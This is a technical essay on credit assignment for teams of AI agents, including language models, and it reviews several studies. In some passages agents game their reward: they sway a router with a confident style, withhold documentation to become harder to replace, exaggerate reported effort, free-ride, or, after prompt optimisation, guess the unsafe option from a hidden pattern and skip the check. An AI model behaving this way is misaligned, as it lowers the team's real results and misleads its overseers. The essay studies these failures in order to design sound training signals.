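Someone still has to choose the default. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, suggest subtracting the average score over all the actions the agent might have taken, with everyone else's actions held fixed, instead of relying on a single default. Under some approximations, this gives the highest learnability of any signal that subtracts a quantity of this kind from the score.

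They tested it on 100 imperfect measuring devices. Each device had an agent that decided whether to include it, and the goal was for the errors of the included devices to cancel out. Agents with this signal did best, followed by a simple search that kept any random change that helped. Agents with shared reward did worst and struggled to learn within the 200 rounds.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, adapted the idea to neural networks in a method called COMA. During training, a second network called a *critic* learns to estimate Q, the total future score that a combination of actions will lead to. Agent i's signal is

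Aᵢ = Q(actual actions) − Σ π(b) · Q(actual actions, but with i doing b)

where the sum runs over every action b open to agent i and π(b) is the probability that it would choose b. In the table of plans and code, C's average is 330 when P's plan is detailed and 240 when it is rough. C's signal is therefore +30 for careful code and −30 for hasty code with a detailed plan, and zero for both with a rough one. The average lead of careful code is again 30.

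The critic matters because the other results needed a formula or simulator to calculate what a different action would have earned. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft, where they could not replay a battle with one action changed. Each agent controlled one unit and saw only its surroundings. They compared COMA with an otherwise similar method that subtracts the expected score of the situation as a whole and ignores which actions the other agents took:

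| Battle | COMA, % won | Ordinary baseline, % won |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines a side | 87 | 83 |
| 5 marines a side | 81 | 71 |
| 5 wraiths a side | 82 | 76 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots a side | 47 | 39 |

COMA did better in all four battles, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap in three of them.

The sum in COMA's formula is impractical to compute for language models because a model could write an astronomical number of different texts. A trainer can sample a few alternatives instead, but must then estimate the outcome each would have led to.

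### What a trainer may subtract

All these methods subtract something from the score without changing the average update. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual rule, which is that a baseline can be anything that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. The condition in Ben-Gal and Tong's earlier result is slightly wider, because it restricts only the baseline's average. Let B be the baseline, aᵢ agent i's output and h what the agent had seen beforehand. If

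E[ B | h, aᵢ ] = E[ B | h ]

then

E[ (G − B) · ∇log π(aᵢ | h) ] = ∇J.

B can therefore vary at random, and it can depend on the outputs of agents working in parallel with agent i.

The proof depends on an agent's probabilities always summing to 1. Making one action more likely must make others less likely, so the term ∇log π averages to zero, as the +0.5 and −0.5 did in C's earlier updates. If B is the same on average in both cases, its effects cancel.

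The baseline doesn't have to be accurate. Ben-Gal and Tong point out that even an untrained critic leaves the average update correct, as long as it doesn't take agent i's output as input. An inaccurate baseline only adds noise, but if the agent can influence the baseline, the average update may be wrong.

The lemma also points to a weakness in COMA, which replaces the actual score with the critic's estimate for the actual actions. Unlike the part COMA subtracts, that estimate depends on what the agent did, so its errors can favour one action over another. Foerster and colleagues' proof that COMA converges assumes, among other things, that the critic has a suitable form and learns sufficiently faster than the agents. A trainer can avoid the problem by subtracting the same average from the actual score, though this adds some noise.

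### Paying only the agent whose answer is used

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that when a router selects one of several agents' answers, training only the selected agent is generally biased. This rule, which they call *winner-take-all*, may seem natural because the other agents had no part in the result.

Their router from the earlier example selects agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. If absence means deletion, the figures for agent 1 are:

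| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team's average score | Agent 1's average pay | Agent 1's contribution | Return taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

When both answers are correct, agent 1 contributes nothing, but winner-take-all gives it an average reward of 0.8. When only agent 1 is correct, its reward equals its contribution. When only agent 2 is correct, agent 1 lowers the team's average from 1 to 0.2 but gets no penalty. In every row, agent 1's reward equals its contribution plus the reward agent 2 would have received in the 80% of cases where the router selects agent 1.

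Whether the extra reward distorts training depends on the router. If the router's probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2 whatever agent 1 writes, agent 1 can't affect how much reward it takes from agent 2. The extra reward then acts as a baseline, and the average update is correct.

A router that rates the answers is different. Suppose agent 1 is right 60% of the time and agent 2 is right 90% of the time. Agent 1 can write in a plain or a confident style, which makes no difference to whether it is right. The router selects its plain answers half the time and its confident ones 80% of the time:

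| Agent 1's style | Agent 1's average pay | Agent 2's average pay | Team's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Confident | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Under winner-take-all, the confident style raises agent 1's reward by 0.18 but lowers the team's score by 0.09, because agent 2 loses 0.27. Agent 1 therefore learns the confident style under winner-take-all and the plain style under shared reward.

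Ben-Gal and Tong prove this relationship for gradients. Winner-take-all moves agent i in the direction that most increases its own expected pay, Uᵢ. The correct direction is the gradient of the sum of everyone's pay, because that sum is the team's score. The bias is therefore −∇ΣUⱼ, where the sum covers the other agents and the gradient is with respect to agent i's parameters.

Winner-take-all ended with a lower score than shared reward in all eight small simulated systems where gradients could be calculated exactly. Measurements on language models did not statistically distinguish the bias from zero, so its practical size probably depends on how easily an agent's writing sways the router.

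They also warn that winner-take-all can favour risky answers over good safe ones. Their proof assumes that the router tends to select better answers, and compares an answer always worth 0.5 with one equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. If the competing answer is worth 0.5, agent 1 earns 0.25 on average for the safe answer and 0.31 for the risky one. But the team's average also rises, from 0.50 to 0.56, because the router selects the other answer more often when the risky one is worth 0. The example therefore doesn't show that the preference for risk is harmful.

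### When a Shapley value is a valid signal

The Shapley value is a weighted average of an agent's marginal contributions, so it is a gradient-correct training signal if all of those contributions are. Whether they are depends on how the trainer defines an absent agent.

Suppose first that the trainer redraws the outputs of absent agents from their current policies. The marginal contribution of agent i to a group S is then

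E[ G | outputs of S and i ] − E[ G | outputs of S ].

The first term averages over the agents outside the group. The gradient of J also averages over them, so the first term gives the same average update as G. The second term doesn't depend on i's output, so it is a valid baseline. Ben-Gal and Tong conclude that every such contribution and the Shapley value are gradient-correct for agents working in parallel.

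This also means the Shapley weights don't affect the direction of learning. When calculated in the same way, leave-one-out credit and the Banzhaf index give the same average update. The trainer could even pick one group at random each time, provided the choice doesn't depend on the agent's output. The axioms that single out the Shapley value may matter for dividing money, but here they can only affect the noise in the updates.

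If the trainer deletes absent agents instead, most of the contributions describe teams that will never do the job. Suppose C can write code that relies on P's plan or code that stands on its own:

| C's code | C alone | P and C | C's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the plan | 20 | 240 | 130 |
| Stands on its own | 120 | 180 | 150 |

If P alone is worth nothing, C's Shapley value is the average of the two middle columns. This value favours code that works on its own, which leaves the real team 60 worse off. The error comes from the column for C alone, which rewards C for being useful without P even though P is always there.

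Leave-one-out credit is the exception under deletion. It is the actual team's score minus the score of the team without the agent's output. In the table, it gives 240 and 180, which favours the better code. But the trainer must rerun the team without that output. In a routed system, for instance, the router must recalculate its probabilities from the remaining answers alone.

Yang and colleagues propose replacing absent agents with a frozen reference model, but this can cause the same error as deleting them. Most of the contributions then measure how well an agent works with the reference models rather than with its current partners.

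### Why shares can mislead

A trainer could also multiply the outcome by a share for each agent. Fixed positive shares only rescale the agents' updates, as equal shares do. If P always gets 90% of the outcome and C gets 10%, P learns faster relative to C. The team still improves, though not in the direction of fastest improvement.

If an agent's share of the credit depends on what it did, training can reward it for lowering the team's outcome. Suppose a language model reads the project log and credits agent C with 30% of the outcome when its code is concise and 40% when it is long. If concise code leads to an outcome of 360 and long code to 340, C's signal is 108 for concise code and 136 for long code. Training therefore favours long code, although it lowers the team's outcome by 20. Winner-take-all is an extreme case, in which an agent's share is either 0% or 100%.

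Other transformations of the score can also mislead, even when they meet Wolpert and Tumer's first requirement. They prove that a signal meets this requirement exactly when it always rises with the score, for any given actions by the others. The square of a positive score meets it. But suppose C has to choose a design before it knows what plan P will write. Design A scores 100 with any plan. Design B scores 180 with a detailed plan and 0 with a rough one, and the two plans are equally likely. A has the higher average score, 100 to 90, but B has the higher average squared score, 16,200 to 10,000, so training on squared scores favours B. Subtracting a baseline can't reverse a comparison of averages in this way.

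### Where the correct direction leads

If a training signal points in the correct direction on average, each agent can learn which small change would help, given how the others behave now. Training can still end at a result that no agent can improve alone but that several could improve together. Tumer and Wolpert note this possibility for cases where every agent has chosen its best action given the others' actions. Similarly, the convergence proof for COMA guarantees only a local maximum.

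Suppose P and C can each use an old or a new file format. The project earns 100 if both use the old one, 150 if both use the new one, and nothing if they differ. If P uses the new format with probability p, C earns the team an average of 150p by using the new format and 100(1 − p) by using the old one. The new format is therefore better for C to use only if p is above 0.4. If both agents start with a 10% chance of using the new format, the correct average update makes both less likely to use it, and they settle on the old format, which earns 100. Difference rewards and COMA have the same average update as shared reward, so they also lead the agents to settle on the old format.

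The direction is also correct only for the score the trainer measured. If the company's sales figure leaves out the harm to customers whose data the software leaks, a gradient-correct signal can train P and C to accept leaks whenever preventing them would reduce sales. Ben-Gal and Tong therefore call gradient correctness a minimal alignment property for signals that come from a shared reward.

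## Can agents gain credit without helping?

Leave-one-out credit is a valid training signal only if an agent can't influence what the team would have achieved without it. On a long project it often can. Suppose an agent decides early on whether to document its work. The documents help its colleagues now, and would also help them carry on if the agent disappeared:

| The agent | Team's outcome | Outcome without the agent | Leave-one-out credit |
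|---|---|---|---|
| Documents its work | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Doesn't document it | 95 | 20 | 75 |

Leaving the work undocumented lowers the team's result by 5 but raises the agent's credit by 35. If the agent starts out equally likely to document or not, its average update is 8.75 towards not documenting, by the same calculation as for C's careful and hasty code. With shared reward, the average update would be 1.25 towards documenting. The Shapley value has the same fault as leave-one-out credit. If the agent could earn nothing alone and we treat the rest of the team as one contributor, the agent's Shapley value is 20 if it documents its work and 37.5 if it doesn't.

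The example breaks the condition that Ben-Gal and Tong set for baselines, because the amount subtracted is 60 after one choice and 20 after the other. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) states a similar condition for credit based on removing an agent. In its experiments, a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer a maths question. The Thinker's credit starts from the team's score minus the score the Solver gets from the question alone. The Solver sees nothing the Thinker wrote in that run when it works alone, so the Thinker's writing can't lower the score that is subtracted.

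On a long project, the trainer can meet the condition by fixing the fallback before the agent acts. With a fallback of 20, the agent's credit is 80 if it documents its work and 75 if it doesn't. One way to find the fallback is to rerun the project from the start without the agent or its documents, much as Wolpert and Tumer reset the followers along with their leader. Estimating it takes less work, but a poor estimate removes less noise. A fallback set in advance also can't account for a market that collapses halfway through.

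The trainer could instead use the shared reward for the whole project, which favours documentation by the correct margin of 5, but this reward is noisier. Ben-Gal and Tong measured the noise for one role before training and found that a removal-based signal had 41% as much noise as the shared reward with three agents, and 9% as much with nine. *s³* (2026), a method for training groups of language models, reduces the noise by comparing each team with independent teams working on the same problem. An agent can't influence those other teams, but its own teammates' luck still affects the comparison.

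The trainer can also combine the two methods, using shared reward for the agent's decision to document and leave-one-out credit for its later actions. Those actions can't change the documents once they are written, so a fallback measured at that point is a valid baseline for the later actions, though not for the decision to document. The trainer has to measure a new fallback whenever the agent has another chance to make itself harder to replace.

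### When one agent pays and another benefits

An agent can also do well by letting others do work that would lower its own reward. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this problem into a game for two language models. Each sees a list of options and their values, but not which option is unsafe. Only the other agent can find that out. To do so, it must make a query, which deducts 0.10 from its reward, and skip an easy question worth 0.35. It can then post an anonymous warning. An agent earns 0.15 for choosing its own best safe option, and each earns another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

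If the agents pass on and use what they learn, and an agent without a warning chooses wrongly, an agent's payoffs are:

| This agent | Other agent queries | Other agent answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

An agent should query only if it is more than 90% sure that the other agent will. If the penalty for a query is 0.20 instead, an agent whose partner queries loses 0.05 by querying too, although its query raises the pair's average payoff by 0.30. This violates Wolpert and Tumer's requirement that an agent's signal rise whenever the team's score does, and is a small example of the conflict in Holmström's theorem.

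To test whether models respond to this conflict, Malenfant told them the payoff rule and scripted the partner to query. A query then cost the model 0.45 in total and created a team bonus of 1.00, of which the model received a stated share. Querying always benefited the team, but the model gained from it only if its share was above 45%. Malenfant repeated the test with nine query costs, for a total of 3,015 decisions per model.

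GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched close to the predicted share, with average errors of 1.3, 3.0 and 2.4 percentage points. Nemotron queried in none of the 405 decisions where querying would have lowered its payoff by 0.05, and in 404 of the 405 where querying would have raised it by 0.05. But models did not always follow an incentive they understood. Fable 5 answered every question about the payoffs correctly, yet still queried in 97.9% of the decisions where this reduced its own payoff, and Opus queried in 46.3%. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent.

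When the models played the whole game themselves, Sol's teams succeeded every time, Opus's teams succeeded 77.8% of the time, Muse Spark 1.1's succeeded 22.2% of the time, and Fable's never succeeded. Of the 14 open-weight models, 11 succeeded less than 2% of the time, but many of these failures had causes other than free-riding. Gemma-2-2B queried at 77.8% of its opportunities, but only 9.2% of opportunities ended with an agent receiving a correct warning and acting on it. Mistral NeMo usually failed to produce a valid answer.

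Sol's query rate fell from 98.9% at a query cost of 0.15 to 4.4% at 0.40, but part of that drop was not shirking, because above 0.30 the team is better off if nobody queries. At 0.25, where an agent could gain by leaving the work to its partner, Sol still queried 80% of the time.

### A perfect score without any checking

Malenfant then used an optimiser called GEPA to improve the models' instructions. GEPA has a model review its past attempts and scores, propose new instructions and keep those that score better. Muse's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

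The unsafe option in the game always had the highest visible value, though nobody had told the models this. All three sets of instructions that GEPA produced for Muse told it to pick the second-highest option. This was the best strategy under the scoring rule, because two agents who guess correctly and answer their own questions average 1.00, compared with 0.55 if both query. The training cases were at fault because they were too alike to distinguish checking from guessing.

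Malenfant's method CREDIT changes the cases as well as how credit is assigned. For each visible case, it creates four versions that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on the visible text can solve all of them. It replays the game, including the warning and the other agent's decision, with and without a query. A query earns credit only if the agent queries in all four versions and the team does better each time than it would with the best alternative to querying. The credit is the smallest of the four gains. CREDIT works on querying, warning and using warnings separately, then on all three together.

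To see what the models had learned, Malenfant froze their instructions and changed the hidden regularity, first removing it and then making the lowest-valued option unsafe. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Model and instructions | Original rule | No rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, original instructions | 22.2 | 89.1 | 100 |
| Muse, GEPA | 100 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Muse, CREDIT | 100 | 100 | 100 |
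| Opus, original instructions | 77.8 | 62.5 | 100 |
| Opus, GEPA | 100 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Opus, CREDIT | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The GEPA figures for Opus are averages over three sets of instructions. With one set, Opus always queried and succeeded everywhere, but with the other two it almost never queried and failed as Muse did. With CREDIT, both models queried at every opportunity. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B queried 99.0% of the time with CREDIT under the original rule, but its teams succeeded in only 42.2% of games, up from 2.9% with GEPA, because they often failed to pass on or use the information.

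CREDIT taught Opus and Muse to query reliably, but not to query only when it helps. Opus still queried every time under the reversed rule, although replays showed that none of those queries improved the score.

It is also unclear how much the credit contributed. In the final stage, the credit was zero for all three sets of Opus instructions, because an uninformed partner would have guessed correctly in at least one of the four versions. The instructions passed because they produced valid answers and correct warnings, and the warnings were used well. The matched cases and the separate stages therefore probably contributed more than the credit did. CREDIT also changes only a model's instructions, so these results don't show what the same credit would do in training that updates a model's parameters.

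### Partners that stop contributing

A shared reward prevents agents from gaining by harming the team, but it doesn't ensure that everyone contributes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied pairs in which one agent plans and monitors the solution to a maths problem and the other carries out the steps. The training method, ReMA, gives every turn the same signal based on the final answer. To measure each agent's influence, the researchers hid one message from the model and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed.

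The second agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero. It often copied the planner's work or wrote nothing. On one maths test, accuracy fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% afterwards, so this was not a useful division of labour.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each run's update by its number of turns, so the update no longer follows the correct gradient. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both succeed, each turn in the short run gets twice the weight. Because runs with an idle agent tended to be shorter, training favoured them. Zhang and colleagues write that short runs also get a smaller penalty when they fail, but dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty per turn larger. The bias towards idleness must therefore come from the successful runs. *s³* averages over all the words a team writes, so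 it too gives each word in a short run more weight.

Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also added a bonus for influential messages and a reward for discarding earlier work when that helped. With all three changes, the second agent's influence grew during training, and average accuracy on seven maths tests was 58.4%, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single trained agent. An influence bonus can also reward a persuasive mistake, since the mistake changes what the next agent writes, so it is safer to add the bonus to the outcome score than to replace the score with it.

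Agents trained on a shared reward do not always idle. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents on one collective reward, without estimating individual contributions. The share of team runs in which an agent planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%. This measures intentions more than useful work, but the share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work also rose, from 40% to 67%.

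Their training did include measures against idleness. It penalised teams that hired fewer agents than their budget allowed. In several tasks where a team could lose points, it also ignored runs that scored exactly zero, because otherwise doing nothing could look better than trying and losing. But doing nothing is sometimes the best choice, and agents can't learn that from training that ignores those runs.

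The habit of helping didn't carry over reliably to games outside training. In one game, each agent decided how much of its money to put into a common fund. On average, agents contributed about half at step 50 of training, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and back to about half at the end. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

An agent can contribute little without exploiting its partners. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), most models gave less to a common fund as the number of generous partners grew, but two of them stopped only once the group had reached its target. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) uses the team's total work to separate free-riding from specialisation. In its cleaning game for five agents, GPT-6-Sol and three other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which suggests free-riding. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning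 at nearly the same rate and maintained their earnings, which suggests specialisation.

### Credit from reports and records

Suppose a company divides the 360 between P and C in proportion to the effort they report. If P doubles its claim, its signal rises from 180 to 240 while the outcome stays the same, so training rewards exaggeration. The company can limit this effect by using such reports only to make a small adjustment to an independently checked result, as Li and colleagues do.

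Another approach is to reward an agent for what the team learns from its report rather than for what the report shows about the agent. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), each agent sees part of a table of ratings, and the team has to find the best option. For each agent, a separate program calculates the probability that each option is the best, given what that agent has seen and heard. The reward for a report increases with the amount it reduces the team's *surprisal*, the sum over agents of −log p, where p is the probability the program gives to the best option. If a report raises one colleague's probability from one quarter to one half, surprisal falls by one bit. This works because the trainer knows the whole table, but the company has no such table for P's forecast of next year's sales.

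Logs may be less objective than they look, because agents write much of what is in them. In the example from Jiang, Zhu and Zhu's method, an agent that only rewrites a piece of evidence gets no credit because the final writer used the original. If the rewriter could get its version to the writer first, the only recorded route to the answer would go through the rewriter, and the finder, rewriter and writer would each get a third of the credit. An automatic log of every message would show who wrote what, but not whether the rewrite was needed. To find out, someone has to rerun the final step with the original evidence and score the answer again.

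### Does the agent need to know the rule?

A flawed rule may do no harm if the agents never discover how to exploit it. If the agent in the first example always documents its work, it never receives the 75. If it skips the documents 1% of the time, the average push towards skipping them is only about 4% as strong as when it skips them half the time. But each push makes skipping more likely, so the next one is stronger.

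Malenfant's experiments show two ways around this protection. Models that knew the payoff rule could follow it without training, although Fable mostly didn't. GEPA found the guessing strategy in all three attempts with Muse and two of three with Opus, without anyone describing the hidden regularity. Neither result shows how often a trained agent would leave its work undocumented to protect its credit. In Malenfant's game, a model could withhold help, but it couldn't increase the loss its absence would cause.

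## How much can be learned from one late result?

Even when a training signal is right on average and safe from exploitation, an agent may learn nothing from it because the company sees too few outcomes for the errors to average out.

Suppose N contributors each add independent noise with a variance of 1 to the outcome. One agent chooses between two actions, and the better one raises the outcome by 1. The agent gets shared reward and tries each action half the time. After n outcomes, each action has an average based on n/2 of them, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of 4N/n. Its standard error is therefore 2√(N/n). The true difference of 1 equals two standard errors when

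1 = 2 · 2√(N/n), which gives n = 16N.

A single contributor needs 16 outcomes to tell which of two actions is better, and an agent in a team of a hundred needs 1,600. Even then, the measured difference has the wrong sign about 2% of the time. If the better action is worth only 0.1, the agent in the team of a hundred needs 160,000 outcomes. A company that launches one product at a time and waits six months for each result would need eight years for 16 outcomes and 800 years for 1,600.

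All hundred agents can learn from the same 1,600 outcomes if they vary their choices independently. A perfect contribution signal, one that removed the noise of the other 99 contributors, would bring the number needed back down to 16. In this example, no division of credit could reduce it further.

Besides being noisy, a single result may carry little information. Suppose a launch either succeeds or fails, and exactly one of 100 agents is at fault. Each launch can at best halve the number of agents that might be responsible, so finding the one at fault can take seven launches, even if chance plays no part in the results and agents can be swapped in and out freely.

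### When success needs everyone

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a learning team almost never gets useful feedback. Each of N agents chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the version used for the proof, the team earns 1 if everyone chooses 1 and nothing otherwise. Under shared reward, an agent's update is zero whenever the team earns nothing. The chance of a step in the right direction is therefore (½)ᴺ, or about one in a thousand for ten agents and one in a million for twenty.

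The variance of the update falls as the team grows, but the average update falls faster. With ten agents, the average is about 1/32 of the standard deviation. Lowe and colleagues call the example "somewhat artificial", though a long project has a similar structure if any one serious mistake ruins the result.

Better credit assignment helps little here. If each agent could compare its action with its own alternatives, as in COMA, it would learn something whenever the other nine all chose 1. It would therefore learn something once in 512 attempts on average, compared with once in 1,024 under shared reward. The team mainly needs a better starting point, or partial results that show it is getting closer.

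Lowe and colleagues' remedy was to train each agent with a critic that receives every agent's observations and actions. They tested this on a task that required communication. After 25,000 training episodes, or complete runs of the task, the agents reached their target in 84% of episodes, compared with 32% for a similar method whose critics each received only one agent's observations and actions.

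### Where the noise comes from

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the noise in an agent's update has three parts. Their result covers any signal that consists of the average outcome given everyone's work, minus a baseline β that the agent can't influence, plus an error ζ that averages zero:

noise = floor + E[ ω(β − B*)² ] + E[ ωζ² ]

Here ω is the squared length of ∇log π, and B* is the best baseline that can be calculated from the other agents' outputs. The floor is what remains when the baseline is B* and there is no error. The middle term measures how far the actual baseline is from B*, and the last term covers luck and estimation errors.

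The earlier table of plans and code shows how much each part can matter. Careful code raised the outcome from 300 to 360 when P's plan was detailed and made no difference when it was rough. Suppose that the market now adds luck with a standard deviation of 90 to every result. Measured in units of the squared average update, C's noise is:

| What the trainer subtracts | Floor | Poor baseline | Market luck | Total | Outcomes needed |
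|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (shared reward) | 1 | 370 | 36 | 407 | 1,628 |
| The overall average, 285 | 1 | 9 | 36 | 46 | 184 |
| What hasty code would have earned with P's plan | 1 | 2 | 36 | 39 | 156 |
| C's average with P's plan | 1 | 0 | 36 | 37 | 148 |

The last column gives the number of outcomes needed for the average update to be two standard errors above zero. Subtracting a constant accounts for most of the reduction in this number. Knowing exactly what P's plan was worth lowers it by only another 36, because most of the remaining noise is market luck, and any signal that contains the actual sales figure also contains that luck. The trainer might do better to subtract the sales of similar products from other companies in the same months. C can't influence those sales, so they are a valid baseline.

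### Three agents and nine agents

Ben-Gal and Tong tested their predictions by having copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, answer school maths problems. A router published one agent's answer, and only that answer received a grade. They committed their predictions to their code repository before collecting the data.

An agent's leave-one-out credit depends on the grades that the other agents' answers would have received. The estimator predicts those grades and corrects its predictions using the observed grades. Suppose that the router picks agent 1's answer 98% of the time and picks agents 2 and 3 1% of the time each. Without agent 1, it would pick each of the others half the time. The estimator gets a grade for agent 2 in only 1% of cases, so it multiplies any prediction error for that grade by 0.5/0.01 = 50. The resulting credit estimate is correct on average but extremely noisy.

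Early in training, this estimate was 1.9 times as noisy as shared reward. By update 150, when the router had become confident, the estimate was 15.4 times as noisy. Ben-Gal and Tong also calculated the exact credit by grading every answer, and it was only 0.26 and 0.48 times as noisy as shared reward at those two points. The exact and estimated credits have the same baseline, so the whole difference comes from the error term.

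They then designed a *hybrid* signal that leaves out the division by small probabilities. Its noise was 0.66 times that of shared reward early on and 0.80 times later. The hybrid is still gradient-correct, but it is no longer an unbiased estimate of what the agent contributed, so it is suitable for training but not for an investigation of that contribution.

The improvement was also fragile. The hybrid predicted a grade from the share of other answers to the same problem that agreed with the answer being graded. When a learned predictor replaced this method, the hybrid became slightly noisier than shared reward. Under GRPO, a common training method that rescales each batch of signals to a standard spread, it was 1.92 times as noisy.

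With three agents, lower noise did not lead to better training. Over seven sets of runs with 500 updates each, average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.3 with the hybrid and 3.4 with the removal estimate. These differences were too small to separate from chance, and all four predictions about training failed. Shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid, so there was little to gain from reducing the noise.

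The second test used nine agents, because each additional agent adds its own luck to shared reward. Three agents stayed untrained. The other six were three identical copies in each of two roles, and each copy in a role learned from a different signal. The copies saw the same problems and the same grades, so comparing them removed the luck of the team. The router picked answers uniformly at random, which kept the estimator from dividing by very small numbers. Ben-Gal and Tong ran 21 teams at five learning rates, which set how far each update moves the model. Average gains in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

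| Learning rate (× 10⁻⁵) | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Removal estimate | Collapsed copies, shared reward | Collapsed copies, removal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 1 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 8 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

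Every signal failed at the highest learning rate, and the formal test used the three lowest rates. In that test, the copy trained on the removal estimate beat the copy trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.000075). The removal estimate worked best at twice the learning rate that was best for shared reward. With each signal at its best rate, the removal estimate gained 5.5 points more than shared reward, although the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20.

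The removal estimate beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, which is not a clear advantage (p = 0.071). The setting favoured winner-take-all, because a random router makes it unbiased. The experiment supports the claim that contribution signals help when most of the noise comes from teammates' luck. It doesn't test projects in which agents build on one another's work for months, because the nine agents never interacted and each team learned from 2,000 grades that arrived at once.

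### Spreading a final reward over steps and agents

Shared reward multiplies the update for every decision in a long project by the same final number. *Reward redistribution* replaces that number with a series of smaller ones that add up to it. Suppose the trainer splits the 360 into 100 for a month of planning, 200 for a month of coding and 60 for a month of checks. The trainer can then multiply the update for a decision in the last month by only 60, because nothing in that month can change the 300 already credited. The 300 is a valid baseline as long as the trainer calculated it without looking at the last month. For a decision in the first month, the trainer must still use the whole 360, because the plan affects everything that follows.

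Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *STAS*, divide the final reward over agents as well as steps:

1. The team completes many episodes. The trainer stores what every agent saw and did at each step, along with one final score per episode.
2. A neural network summarises each agent's history up to each step. A mask hides everything that came later.
3. A second network looks at all the agents at one step. It hides a random group of them and outputs a number that stands for one agent's marginal contribution to the rest. The average over a few random groups serves as an estimate of the agent's Shapley value.
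4. The trainer adds up these numbers over all agents and steps and adjusts both networks to bring the sum closer to the actual final score.
5. Each agent then trains on its own numbers as if they were immediate rewards.

One test of the credit-assignment method STAS used a game in which Alice must find a key that frees Bob, and Bob must find one that frees Alice, before they can reach a treasure together. The agents learned their score only at the end. After 30,000 episodes, teams trained with STAS reached the treasure about 90% of the time. An earlier method based on Shapley values began to improve only after 60,000 episodes and reached about 65%, and a third method, COMA, never succeeded.

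The weak point is step 4, which checks only the total. If P and C always do well or badly together, crediting P with 300 and C with 60 fits the scores exactly as well as the reverse. The network can separate them only if their performance varies independently across many episodes. It is also never trained on a run in which an agent was actually absent, so its "marginal contributions" don't measure what a smaller team would achieve. Chen and colleagues believe their network preserves the properties of exact marginal contributions, but they don't prove it.

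As a partial check, they compared the credits in a hunting game with how close each predator was to its prey. The correlation was 0.36, versus 0.27 for the earlier Shapley method and almost zero for COMA. Closeness is a rough standard, though, because a predator that cuts off an escape route from a distance may contribute a lot.

Step 5 can also teach an agent to act against the team's interest. Suppose a clearer plan lowers P's own credit by 10, because it takes longer to write, and raises C's credit by 30. The team gains 20, but P trains only on its own credit and learns to write the less clear plan. Giving P the sum of everyone's later credits would correct this, but it would also bring back the noise from P's teammates.

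TAR², which Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2025, multiplies the final score by a learned weight for each step and another for each agent at that step. They argue that this preserves the optimal policies by relating it to *potential-based reward shaping*, in which the trainer assigns a potential to each situation and adds the change in potential to the reward at every step. The additions cancel over an episode, except for the potentials at the start and the end. If the final potential is fixed at zero, no action can change the total added. Shares of a score need some further restriction, because an agent may be able to affect its own weight, as C did when longer code earned it a larger share.

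### Replaying a run with different choices

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, measure each step's effect by replaying the run. They treat a single agent's steps as the players in a Shapley calculation, so their method divides credit among steps over time but not among agents.

After recording a run, the algorithm picks a random set of steps and replays the run from the start. At the chosen steps, it draws a new action from a baseline policy. At the other steps, it repeats the original action while the replay is in the same situation as the original run, and otherwise lets the agent choose again. It reuses the original run's random outcomes wherever both the situation and the action are unchanged. The value of the chosen set is the original score minus the replay's score. The usual Shapley weights then turn these values into one credit per step,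 and the credits add up to the original score minus the score of a run in which every action is redrawn.

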